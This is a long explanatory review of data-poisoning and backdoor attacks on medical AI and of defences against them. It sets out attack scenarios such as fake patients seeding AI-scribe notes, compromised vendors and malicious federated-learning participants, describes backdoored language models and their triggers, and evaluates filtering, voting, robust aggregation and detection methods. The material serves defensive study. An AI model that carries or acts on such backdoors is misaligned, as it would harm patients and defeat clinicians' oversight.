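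Abtahi and colleagues also describe 50 hospitals that pool a million images, including 250 poisoned ones from a single hospital. They say this share, 0.025%, is invisible to statistical checks. But those 250 images are 1.25% of the 20,000 that the hospital contributed. The poisoned images would therefore be fifty times as concentrated if each hospital's data were checked separately, although 1.25% could still pass for ordinary labelling error.

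In the fake-patient scenario, the attacker does not need an employee's help. The attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted histories. In one example, they describe unusual heart symptoms that began after a change of diet and play them down as stress. An AI scribe writes these histories into the medical record, and the health system later trains its diagnostic models on the notes. Paying each person $100 to $400 would cost $20,000 to $200,000 in total.

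That budget covers little beyond the actors. Several hundred people would have to keep the secret for more than a year, while doctors examined them and ordered tests. The effect also depends on what the model learns from the visits. If the fake patients are healthy, records saying they have no heart disease are correct. The model would be misled only to the extent that the actors' phrases became more common among healthy people than among real heart patients, and this would harm real patients who happened to use those phrases. Abtahi and colleagues themselves describe this scenario as without precedent.

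They argue that privacy law would slow the discovery of such a scheme. To spot coordinated patients, a hospital has to compare visits across many people, which the US health privacy rules (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict. Many institutions avoid such comparisons altogether for fear of breaking the rules.

The argument is somewhat convincing for fake patients, but Abtahi and colleagues do not measure the delay. They also accept that both laws allow data processing for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, and they describe the obstacles as practical ones that hospitals can overcome. Many useful checks, such as having a second radiologist relabel a random sample of a hospital's scans, do not require linking patients to one another.

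The compromised vendor is the most worrying of the eight scenarios. An attacker adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples while a company is training a medical foundation model, and the hospitals that buy the model fine-tune it without removing the backdoor. Each hospital sees only a few odd cases. Abtahi and colleagues warn that building a model in-house does not avoid the problem, because hospitals usually start from someone else's pretrained model and have fewer security specialists than a large company.

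Their precedent is SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers used to reach thousands of organisations in 2020. Those hackers tampered with program code, not training data. An intruder with similar access to an AI company might alter the model's parameters directly, which would be quicker than poisoning its training data. The scenario is a good reason to worry about suppliers, but weaker evidence that an attack would use data poisoning.

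### Has anyone poisoned a clinical system?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning the training data of an AI system in clinical use. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Farhad Abtahi said he was not suggesting that such attacks were already happening in health care and stressed that the cases were hypothetical. But the conclusion of his team's paper treats a real attack as only a matter of time.

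The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI and automated systems, includes several medical incidents. One entry covers a study of 8,061 surgical robot malfunctions between 2000 and 2013, 144 of which involved a death. Another concerns Pieces Technologies, which settled with the Texas attorney general in 2024 over allegations that it had exaggerated the accuracy of its clinical documentation software. Others involve leaked medical records. None of these incidents involved poisoned training data.

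Outside medicine, people have manipulated what AI systems learn. The cases that INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, treats as prominent include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016, and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. They also include 2023 attacks on Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, but these were demonstrations by researchers.

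Two entries in the OECD's AI incident monitor come closer to health care. One, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), classifies the bixonimania affair as an incident. But the false texts were part of an experiment, and the chatbots were general-purpose products, not clinical systems.

The other entry, the OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), describes a covert trade in China that plants false data and backdoors in large AI models. The machine-written summary mentions misinformation, disrupted markets and threats to public safety, but no particular hospital or clinical product. If the account is right, some people already make money from this kind of manipulation.

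The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried one. Incident databases depend on someone noticing and reporting a problem, and a few extra missed diagnoses at a hospital have many likelier explanations than sabotage. A backdoor that nobody has triggered causes no harm to report. A large, obvious attack on a widely used clinical system is unlikely to have happened, because a sudden rise in errors across many hospitals would probably have led to an investigation.

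### Why would anyone bother?

Abtahi and colleagues list five possible aims for an attacker: harming patients from a particular group, sabotaging an institution, damaging a competitor, acting on an ideology, and changing clinical or financial decisions for personal gain. An attacker has quicker ways to achieve several of these than data poisoning.

Criminals who want money already have ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* page records that a ransomware attack on 3 June 2024 hit Synnovis, which runs pathology tests for hospitals in south-east London, and greatly reduced the number of tests it could process. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that one mental health trust counted 122 safety incidents involving wrong, missing or late results, another trust cancelled more than 11,000 appointments, and a third trust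 recorded no harm. These numbers cannot be added together because the trusts counted different things, but they describe real disruption to patients, which no known poisoning attack on a clinical system has caused.

AI can make extortion easier without any poisoning. The AI Incident Database's *Healthcare organizations* page links to an August 2025 report in which Anthropic described criminals using its Claude models in a large extortion campaign. Poisoning a model gives a blackmailer much less leverage. A hospital has no reason to pay if it doesn't know about the attack, and once it knows, it can switch the model off and return to its older way of working. A blackmailer could claim to have poisoned a model, but the threat would work about as well if the claim were false.

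Prompt injection is usually a faster way to manipulate a language model than data poisoning. Akinci D'Antonoli, a speaker at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, said that anyone with an internet connection and some curiosity could now attempt it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*. If the model can act through other software, a hidden instruction may trigger those actions at once. Patil and colleagues judge that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act on their own. Poisoning lasts longer, though, because prompt injection has to reach the model each time.

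That persistence would appeal most to a patient attacker who wants to stay hidden. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that a hostile state might plant a backdoor in a widely used model and keep it for a crisis. The state would need to be confident that the backdoor would survive years of fine-tuning and software updates, and it would need a way to present the trigger during the crisis. Breaking into hospital networks would cause more predictable damage.

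An attacker might also harm medical AI without meaning to. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to make general chatbots useless by corrupting their training data, and warns of collateral damage. Patients ask these chatbots about their health, and hospitals build tools on similar models. Filters remove crude nonsense most easily, but plausible false statements could stay in the training data longer.

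Commercial promotion seems the most likely motive for planting false medical text. A supplement seller gains from every chatbot that recommends the product, does not need access to a hospital, and can pass the text off as ordinary marketing. The seller may not need to reach the training data, because a chatbot can find a planted page through live web search. The same page may also enter a later training set without further effort by the seller.

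## Can poisoned data be kept out or made harmless during training?

The first defence against poisoned data is to control who can change it and to record every change. A hospital can do this with standard security tools.

### Hashes, signatures and label logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel of a scan changes the code, and it is impractical to make a second file with the same code if the hash function is sound. If the archive stores each scan's hash on arrival, the developer can recompute the hashes before training and find every file altered since then. The scanner or clinician can also add a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret key, which lets anyone check which scanner or clinician signed the file.

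Labels need their own log because they often change for legitimate reasons, such as a biopsy that overturns a radiologist's first reading. The log records the old label, the new one, who made the change and when, and nobody can edit past entries. A developer can search it for odd patterns, such as one account changing 200 pneumonia labels to "no finding" in a month.

These tools stop several of the attacks described earlier. An outsider who breaks into the archive must also steal a key to alter stored scans unnoticed. Someone who buys an expired web domain cannot swap the images in a public dataset if the publisher lists a hash beside each address. A technician who can add scans but not edit labels would have to use clean-label poisoning, which is harder.

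But a hash shows only that a file is unchanged, and a signature shows only who supplied it, so false data can pass both checks. The insiders Abtahi and colleagues describe have legitimate access, so their false scans would have correct hashes and valid signatures, as would the notes from fake patients. A hospital can require a second reader for label changes and limit how much data one account can supply, but the limit has to be very low to stop an attack that needs only a few hundred samples.

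Records help most after someone has found a problem. If an investigation identifies a dishonest account, the developer can use them to find every item that account added or changed, remove those items and retrain the model.

### Looking for samples that stand out

The next step is to search for poison that is already in the dataset. Most filters assume that a poisoned sample differs from the clean data in some way. Cinà and colleagues argue that it must, or it would not affect training. The difference may be hard to see in the pixels, so many filters examine a network's features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes for each image.

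Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built such a filter:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the images with one label, compute their features $R(x_i)$ and subtract the average, $\bar{R}$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these features vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction, $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$.
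5. Remove the images with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and train a new network on what is left.

In the earlier example, 100 pneumonia X-rays have a white square and the label "no finding". The network's features amplify the signal from the square, so these 100 images form a cluster separate from the healthy X-rays. The images then vary most along the direction that separates the two groups.

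Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. With 250 poisoned images, the network misclassified about 90% of triggered test images. After filtering and retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's. The same calculation did not work on raw pixels.

The developer has to guess how many images are poisoned, and the filter then removes one and a half times that number from each label. If the guess is 250 and there are ten labels, the filter removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean.

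Poisoned images are also harder to separate from clean ones when they are rare. The mathematical guarantee requires the average features of the two groups to be at least $\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}\,\sigma$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of images with a given label that are poisoned and $\sigma$ is an upper limit on the spread within each group. The required distance is about $11\sigma$ when 5% of the images are poisoned and about $155\sigma$ when 250 in a million are. The filter may still work at shorter distances, but without a guarantee.

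Attackers can also design poison that does not form a separate cluster. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. In each test, the researchers poisoned 100 of 800 images and allowed the spectral filter to flag 135. The filter found none of the poisoned images in most tests, even though the researchers had specified which label to search. *Witches' Brew* (2020) reports a similar result for another attack. An outlier filter removed 500 images, 248 of them poisoned, while removing 500 at random would have caught 200.

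Nearest-neighbour filtering uses labels as well as features. For each image, the program finds the $k$ images with the most similar features and removes the image if its label differs from their most common one. An X-ray labelled "no finding" would be removed if most of its $k$ neighbours were labelled "pneumonia". This should catch scattered false labels, but it would fail if an attacker had flipped most of the labels in one patient group, because the neighbours would then have the same false label.

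### Cleaning from a few verified examples

A developer who has already found some of the poison can search for more like it. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, needed only 22 verified CIFAR-10 images: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. They trained a network on a separate picture collection to compute features, then gave each remaining image $i$ an estimated probability of being poisoned:

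$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes every image that scores 0.5 or more.

The researchers first tested SAGE against three attacks that use 500 correctly labelled poisoned images to make a network misclassify one chosen image. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average, but a third to a half of the 769 to 995 images it removed were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in 0% to 5% with SAGE. A nearest-neighbour filter found only 19 to 219 of the poisoned images. EPIC, which removes images whose effect on training differs from that of the others, discarded 18% to 40% of the dataset.

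Some of the drop in attack success may have another cause. In the tests that trained networks from scratch, accuracy was about 95% without a defence and 90% with SAGE, which removed less than 2% of the images. Accuracy fell just as far with the nearest-neighbour filter, which removed about 0.5%. Such small deletions should not lower accuracy by five points, so something else about the training probably differed, and it may have weakened the attacks too. The number of poisons found is therefore better evidence for SAGE than the attack success rates.

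Backdoors were harder to remove. SAGE cut the attack success rate of four backdoors from 90–94% to 13–46%.

A hospital would struggle to obtain the two confirmed poisons, because someone has to discover the attack first. Han, Atefi and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons that kept their correct labels. The verified clean images also need to cover every class. When the researchers drew these images at random, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when the set was balanced. The researchers warn that SAGE may perform worse on medical scans, because its network was trained on everyday pictures.

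### Rare diseases can look like poison

A filter that removes unusual samples may also remove cases of rare diseases. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 10,000 chest X-rays show a rare lung disease, and a filter deletes the 1% of images that look most unusual. Those 100 images could include all 20. The model would then not learn to recognise the disease, and its overall accuracy would barely change.

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on photographs of birds and faces. In one test, a network learned to identify blond people, and blond men were by far the smallest group. EPIC deleted most of the poisoned photographs and a similar share of the photographs of blond men. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers kept EPIC from deleting blond men. Overall accuracy was 94% either way. Across four tests, the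 worst-served group lost 3 to 14 percentage points of accuracy.

Training methods that help a model learn from small groups can also help an attacker. One common technique trains a first network, finds the images it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight when training a second. In the face test, this technique picked out 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poisoned images. The backdoor succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers did not give the poisoned images extra weight. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a rule based on how badly the network fits each sample cannot separate poisoned samples from those of a genuine minority.

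The same mechanism would apply to rare diseases, though the size of the loss is unknown. A hospital could limit the damage by sending flagged scans to a specialist instead of deleting them. The specialist might miss a well-disguised poisoned scan but would recognise a genuine case of the disease. Specialists could manage to review 100 scans out of 10,000, but not 40% of a large dataset.

### Rewriting the training text

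Developers of language models can change suspicious text instead of removing it. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had one language model rewrite every fine-tuning example before another model learned from it, aiming to remove both the trigger and the harmful answer. For each example, a search program found similar harmless texts in a trusted collection, and the rewriting model used them as a guide.

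They tested five backdoors on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and counted how often a trigger made a model comply with a harmful request. The average attack success rate was 74.6% without a defence, 40.2% with rewriting alone and 30.7% when the rewriting model also saw the harmless texts. For one model and backdoor, the whole process took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.7. On seven general benchmarks, models trained on text rewritten with the harmless examples scored as well on average as models trained on the original text.

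Rewriting also weakened poison that needs no trigger. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious, the models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests. Rewriting reduced this to between 26% and 35%, which was still well above the pre-attack rate of less than 3% in two of the models.

In these tests, the poisoned data trained models to answer requests they should refuse. A false medical claim is harder to remove by rewriting because it can read like ordinary advice. A rewriting model that does not know the right dose of a drug may make the sentence clearer but keep the wrong dose. In the experiment on web comments described earlier, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted false claims. Rewriting could also introduce mistakes into correct clinical notes, and general benchmarks would not reveal those mistakes.

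### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can weaken remaining poison. In the fever experiment, correct samples on the same topic partly offset false medical reasoning. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can strengthen some backdoors.

One of their experiments used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training set also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After training, the researchers added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

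In the poisoned data, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so the network can associate the label 7 with the combination. Adding clean images of the same digits shows that the digits alone do not lead to that label. The network then associates the label with the patch, and the backdoor spreads to digits that the attacker never poisoned. On the digits 0 to 4, the patch worked almost every time with or without the added clean images.

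The effect was larger in a language model with 8 billion parameters. To make the poison, the researchers instructed a copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered him in German 72% of the time.

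Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model of this result. The share of the behaviour that the trained model picks up is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

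A hospital network that checks each contribution separately might miss a backdoor. It might find none in a trial model trained on one hospital's scans, but combining those scans with similar ones from elsewhere could then produce one in the final model. Testing a model trained on the combined scans would be safer.

But the effect occurs only if the poisoned examples share a feature that the clean ones lack and there are enough of them, about 500 in the German experiment. The false explanations about fever had no trigger to serve as that feature. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models and used no medical data.

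### Voting among separately trained models

Some training methods come with a proof that a limited number of poisoned samples cannot change an answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use a vote:

1. A hash of each training sample assigns it to one of $k$ groups. The assignment depends only on that sample, so adding others cannot move it.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
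3. Every model classifies a new scan, and the label with the most votes wins.

An added sample reaches only one model and can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for pneumonia. Each changed vote takes one from the leader and gives one to its rival, so it narrows the gap of 40 by two. Twenty poisoned samples, each in a different group, could produce a tie at most. In general, the number of tolerated changes is

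$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the leading label and its rival. The value of $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise, so the 70–30 vote tolerates 19 or 20 added samples. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes because it removes one sample and adds another, possibly in a different group. The same vote therefore tolerates only about ten altered scans.

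The proof holds regardless of what the poisoned data contains. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger alone would not fool an unpoisoned model.

The drawback is that each model learns from little data. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, each trained on about 1,000 images, the average model was right 56.4% of the time and the majority vote was right 70.2% of the time. Tran and colleagues' networks, which had a different design and used all the data, reached 92% to 93%. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and provably would not change if up to nine training samples were added or removed. Using 250 models lowered the vote's accuracy to 55.7% and this limit to five samples, because the weaker models agreed less often.

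The leading label would need about 500 more votes than its rival to withstand 250 added images, as in the hypothetical lung cancer case. With 1,000 models, that means a vote of about 750 to 250, and each model would learn from only 1,000 of the million images. If 300 of the million showed a rare cancer, most models would be trained without a single example of it. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that there is little room for improvement, because voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee if its conjecture is true.

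The defense loses much less accuracy if the developer trusts the images and doubts only the labels. Levine and Feizi's second method learns features from all the images without using labels, then trains each model on one group's labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0%, and half of the test images were provably safe against 392 flipped labels. The method would suit a hospital that has signed scans but a label file that many people can edit.

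### One harmful hospital in a shared model

Federated learning also divides the data, but the hospitals train one model together instead of taking a vote. In each round, a central server sends out the current model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' data and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server then averages the updates. A dishonest hospital can train on poisoned data or make up an update.

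Suppose five hospitals return 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −6.0 for one parameter. Their mean is

$$\frac{1.0+1.1+0.9+1.0-6.0}{5}=-0.4,$$

so one hospital has reversed the direction of the change. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 1.0. Methods like this, which limit the influence of extreme updates, are called robust averaging. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and gives 0.97 here. Centred clipping limits how far any hospital can pull the average.

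Plain averaging gives little protection against backdoors. In *Secure yet fragile*, a study of federated models for medical images, triggers succeeded up to 99.93% of the time on one set of tissue images and up to 100% on another.

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested robust averaging on three datasets from real medical centres: one from four hospitals that treat heart disease, one from six skin centres, and one covering breast cancer patients in six regions. Malkani made each hospital the attacker in turn, using flipped labels, reversed updates, random noise and subtler changes.

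With plain averaging and equal weights, one attacker reduced performance by 9.4 percentage points on the skin data and 8.8 on the breast cancer data. Robust methods limited the losses to 2.2 to 5.5 points on the skin data and 1.5 to 2.9 points on the breast cancer data. On the heart data, robust averaging with equal weights hardly helped, as accuracy under attack was 64% to 65% with or without it.

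### Why small hospital networks are hard to protect

Some robust methods need more hospitals than a typical medical network has. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five participants to tolerate one attacker, and Bulyan, a stricter method, needs seven.

When a large hospital attacks, the others also lose its honest data. Malkani separated this loss from the effect of the attack by retraining without that hospital. The table shows the results when the largest participant attacked, which was Cleveland in the heart data (41% of patients) and the centre with 53% of the images in the skin data. "Lost data" is the change in performance when the hospital is absent, and "attack" is the further change when it sends harmful updates instead. All values are percentage points.

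| Averaging method | Heart, lost data | Heart, attack | Skin, lost data | Skin, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | −8.2 | −7.2 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Mean, weighted by size | −1.9 | −15.7 | −15.9 | −17.6 |
| Median, equal weights | −19.1 | +0.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median, weighted by size | −4.5 | −4.3 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | −19.0 | −1.2 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
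| Centred clipping, weighted by size | −3.1 | −11.1 | −15.6 | −16.1 |

Weighting centres by size worked very badly on the skin data. A weighted median is the point with half of the total weight on each side, so the centre with 53% of the images determined the result by itself, even when all six centres were honest.

Malkani recommends centred clipping with equal weights, which did almost no harm when every hospital was honest. The skin results support this choice, but the heart results are less clear. When Cleveland attacked, clipping with equal weights blocked most of the attack itself. But the total loss, which is what patients would experience, was 20.2 points with clipping and only 8.8 with the weighted median.

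Honest hospitals also differ from one another, because they treat different patients and use different equipment. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* notes that these differences make a malicious participant harder to detect. They can also make an honest one look suspicious. In the heart data, the Swiss hospital had only 30 training patients and sent the most unusual updates. Even when hospitals had nominally equal weights, robust methods gave it only 49% to 66% of an equal share of influence. On the skin data, these methods mostly discounted the largest centre instead.

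*ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing such methods, includes a step that makes the updates more alike before robust averaging, so that the server discards fewer legitimate ones. One version first averages the updates within small groups of hospitals, but Malkani points out that four hospitals are too few for it.

An attacker can exploit the normal variation among honest hospitals' updates by sending an update that stays within it. On the heart data, such an attack lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital by 9.5 points when updates were combined using the median, but by only 0.3 points when they were simply averaged. Malkani did not test backdoors, which could be harder to stop because a hospital that trains normally on a few poisoned scans may send an update that looks ordinary. The models were simple, so the figures may not apply to large image networks.

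Privacy protection can also make poisoned updates harder to filter out. Updates can reveal information about patients, so some systems hide them with secure aggregation. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The numbers cancel in the total, so the server can recover only the sum. In the example with five hospitals, it could calculate the sum of −2.0 and the mean of −0.4, but it could not find the median or identify which hospital sent −6.0.

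Cryptographic checks can partly solve this by proving that a hidden update is within a size limit, though they require extra computation. With a limit of 1.5 in either direction, the dishonest hospital could send no less than −1.5, and the mean would be 0.5. The model would move in the right direction at half the proper speed. However, an update that plants a backdoor would still get through if it were within the limit.

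## Can a poisoned model be caught before or during clinical use?

A hospital that buys a finished model can rarely use the defences in the previous section, because they require the training data or control over training, and the vendor has both. Abtahi and colleagues warn that legal and contractual barriers keep buyers from investigating a commercial model in depth, and that a vendor who discovers an attack has reasons to hide it. Downloading an open model does not solve the problem. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for finding triggers in poisoned language models, covers cases where the attacker may have deleted the poisoned data and the person checking the model has no clean version to compare it with.

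A hospital can examine a model's parameters if the vendor supplies them. Otherwise it has to judge the model by its answers and by what later happens to patients.

### Signs of poisoning in the weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights (its parameters), so poisoned data might leave a visible mark there. Yang and colleagues, who had trained models to advise against vaccines and recommend dangerous drug pairs, looked for such a mark in Llama-3.3 70B. They had fine-tuned it with a method called LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

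$$W' = W + BA.$$

The researchers compared the largest absolute values in these matrices after training on 0%, 50% and 100% harmful answers. The values tended to be larger when more of the answers were harmful, and the difference was clearer in $B$ than in $A$.

They then tried to weaken the attack by shrinking the weights, replacing each value $x$ with $x(1-\alpha e^{-x})$. This worked best on X-ray advice, where the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 72%. It was less effective on the tasks where the attack was strongest.

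That drop is surprisingly large. LoRA weights are normally close to zero, where $e^{-x}$ is about 1, so the formula shrinks each weight by a fraction of roughly $\alpha$. The team tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.002 to 0.016, so the reduction is at most about 1.6%. If the published formula is the one they used, other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

Yang and colleagues also point out that a single model's weights are hard to judge without a baseline. Their baseline was a clean model trained on the same patient notes with the same settings, which a hospital would not have. Longer training can also enlarge the weights. The smallest share of poisoned data in their comparison was 50%, so the test may miss an attack that needs only a few hundred samples in a large dataset.

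### Rewording the question

A hospital that can only type questions into a model can look for signs of poisoning by asking each question in several ways. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the prompts given to the poisoned models. Attack success fell by an average of 42.65% for GPT-4o and 16.87% for Llama-3.3 70B. The fine-tuning data used the same wording for every patient within a task, so the models probably learned to associate the harmful advice partly with that wording, much as a backdoored model does with a trigger. A model whose advice changes with the phrasing would therefore be worth investigating.

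An attacker can defeat this test by varying the wording during training. When the researchers did so, rewording the questions lowered attack success by only 10.46% for GPT-4o and raised it by 1.08% for Llama. A model that has learned a false claim thoroughly will repeat it however the doctor words the question. Unpoisoned models also sometimes change their answers when the wording changes, so the hospital would need to know how often they normally do.

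Asking another language model to judge the answers did not help. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4 distinguished clean from malicious answers with an accuracy below 1%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the figure probably means GPT-4 recognised fewer than 1% of the malicious answers.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Rewording a question is unlikely to produce a trigger such as "cf". *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a way to search for unknown triggers by repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it as the next input. Language models tend to produce text like their training data, so a poisoned model may eventually output its trigger and set off the backdoor. In tests on several open models, this method exposed backdoors more reliably than sending the same prompts repeatedly.

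Another method, *ConfGuard* (2025), checks the model while people are using it. Backdoored models often produce the attacker's text with unusually high and steady confidence in every token, and ConfGuard flags this pattern. The check needs little extra computation, but it is best suited to attacks that always produce the same text. Yang and colleagues' poisoned models wrote a different justification for each patient, so they may not show this pattern.

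### Repairing a suspect prompt

Khan and colleagues designed their repair method, DePLe, for the backdoored prompts described earlier, which are short series of numbers. The hospital needs the suspect prompt and a small set of verified images, which in the tests meant 32 for each class. It then trains a new prompt, $p$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\big\|f_T(t_i')-f_T(t_i)\big\|^2 .$$

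The first term is the new prompt's error on the verified images. In the second, $t_i'$ and $t_i$ are the sentences for label $i$ built from the old and new prompts, $f_T$ is the text encoder and $c$ is the number of labels. Because this term is subtracted, moving the new sentences' encodings away from the old ones lowers the loss. The attacker had placed the old encodings so that any image with the trigger would match the target label, and moving the new ones away should break that match. The encoder's outputs all have length 1, so the squared distance can't exceed 4, which limits how much training can lower the loss this way.

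Khan and colleagues compared DePLe with simple changes to the incoming image, such as blurring or heavy JPEG compression. Both can damage the faint noise that is part of the trigger. The table gives averages over their twelve model-dataset pairs.

| Treatment | Attack success, average | Attack success, range | Clean accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 82.0–100% | 74.7% |
| Blurring | 72.0% | 51.8–91.4% | 73.6% |
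| JPEG compression | 66.2% | 45.3–88.4% | 69.4% |
| DePLe | 39.6% | 5.1–66.6% | 76.8% |

DePLe did best with MedCLIP on COVID X-rays, where it cut attack success from 99.6% to 5.1%. It did worst with QuiltNet on the Kather tissue images, where attacks still succeeded 66.6% of the time. Compression cut attack success to 45.3% in the same test, but it lowered clean accuracy from 89.3% to 77.5%, while DePLe raised it to 96.2%.

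An attack that still works 40% of the time is dangerous. Some of its remaining success may come from the noise itself, because the attacker tuned the noise against an image encoder that DePLe does not change. Such noise could cause errors even with an unpoisoned prompt.

A hospital with enough verified images to use DePLe could instead discard the suspect prompt and train a new one in the ordinary way. Khan and colleagues tried this and found that the gain in clean accuracy on Kather disappeared, but they do not report how often the attack succeeded, so it is unclear how much protection comes from pushing the new prompt away from the old one. They also leave attackers who know about DePLe to future work. DePLe assumes a sound foundation model, so it would not remove a backdoor introduced through a vendor's pretraining data.

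### Checking answers against a database of facts

The hospital can also leave the model as it is and check each answer before a doctor or patient sees it. Alber and colleagues built such a screen from a knowledge graph of 416,302 triplets that link 21,706 medical concepts. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the answer and turns each medical claim into a triplet. "Insulin treats low blood sugar" becomes "insulin, treats, low blood sugar".
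2. A small language model trained on PubMed searches finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. A program looks up the resulting triplet in the graph.
4. If the claim contains a negation, the program reverses the result. The graph does not list aspirin as a treatment for haemorrhagic stroke, so the claim that aspirin does not treat it passes.
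5. The screen flags the answer if it contains a claim that the graph does not support.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, a measure called recall. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were harmful, which is its precision. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.803\times 0.919}{0.803+0.919}\approx 85.7\%.$$

This score is less impressive than it looks. The screen classified 78.1% of all passages correctly, which is consistent with the other two figures only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful. In that case, the screen also flagged about 56% of the sound passages, and a program that flagged every passage would have had an F1 of about 83%.

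Many of the false alarms seem to come from the first step, extracting the triplets. With triplets extracted by hand, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 22%, although the mix of passages was apparently different.

High recall can even be a sign of a poor graph. Alber and colleagues also tried the UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies from the US National Institutes of Health. It contained only about 11% of the true relations they tested and had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. Yet recall rose to 94.5%, because a graph with more gaps flags more claims, both true and false.

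### Why most alarms would be false

Harmful answers should be much rarer in a clinic than in this test. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 answers are harmful and that the screen wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, a generous assumption given the results above. It would catch about 9 of the 10 harmful answers and flag 99 of the 990 sound ones. The chance that a flagged answer is harmful would be

$$\frac{0.919\times 0.01}{0.919\times 0.01+0.10\times 0.99}\approx 8.5\%.$$

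About eleven of every twelve alarms would be false, and doctors would probably start to ignore them. With a false-alarm rate of 56%, the screen would flag more than 550 sound answers to catch the same nine bad ones.

The screen might be more useful before a hospital buys a model. The hospital could ask two models the same questions about 50 drugs and compare how often the screen flags each drug, without having to trust any single flag. Gaps in the graph would affect both models about equally, so a drug flagged much more often in one model would stand out.

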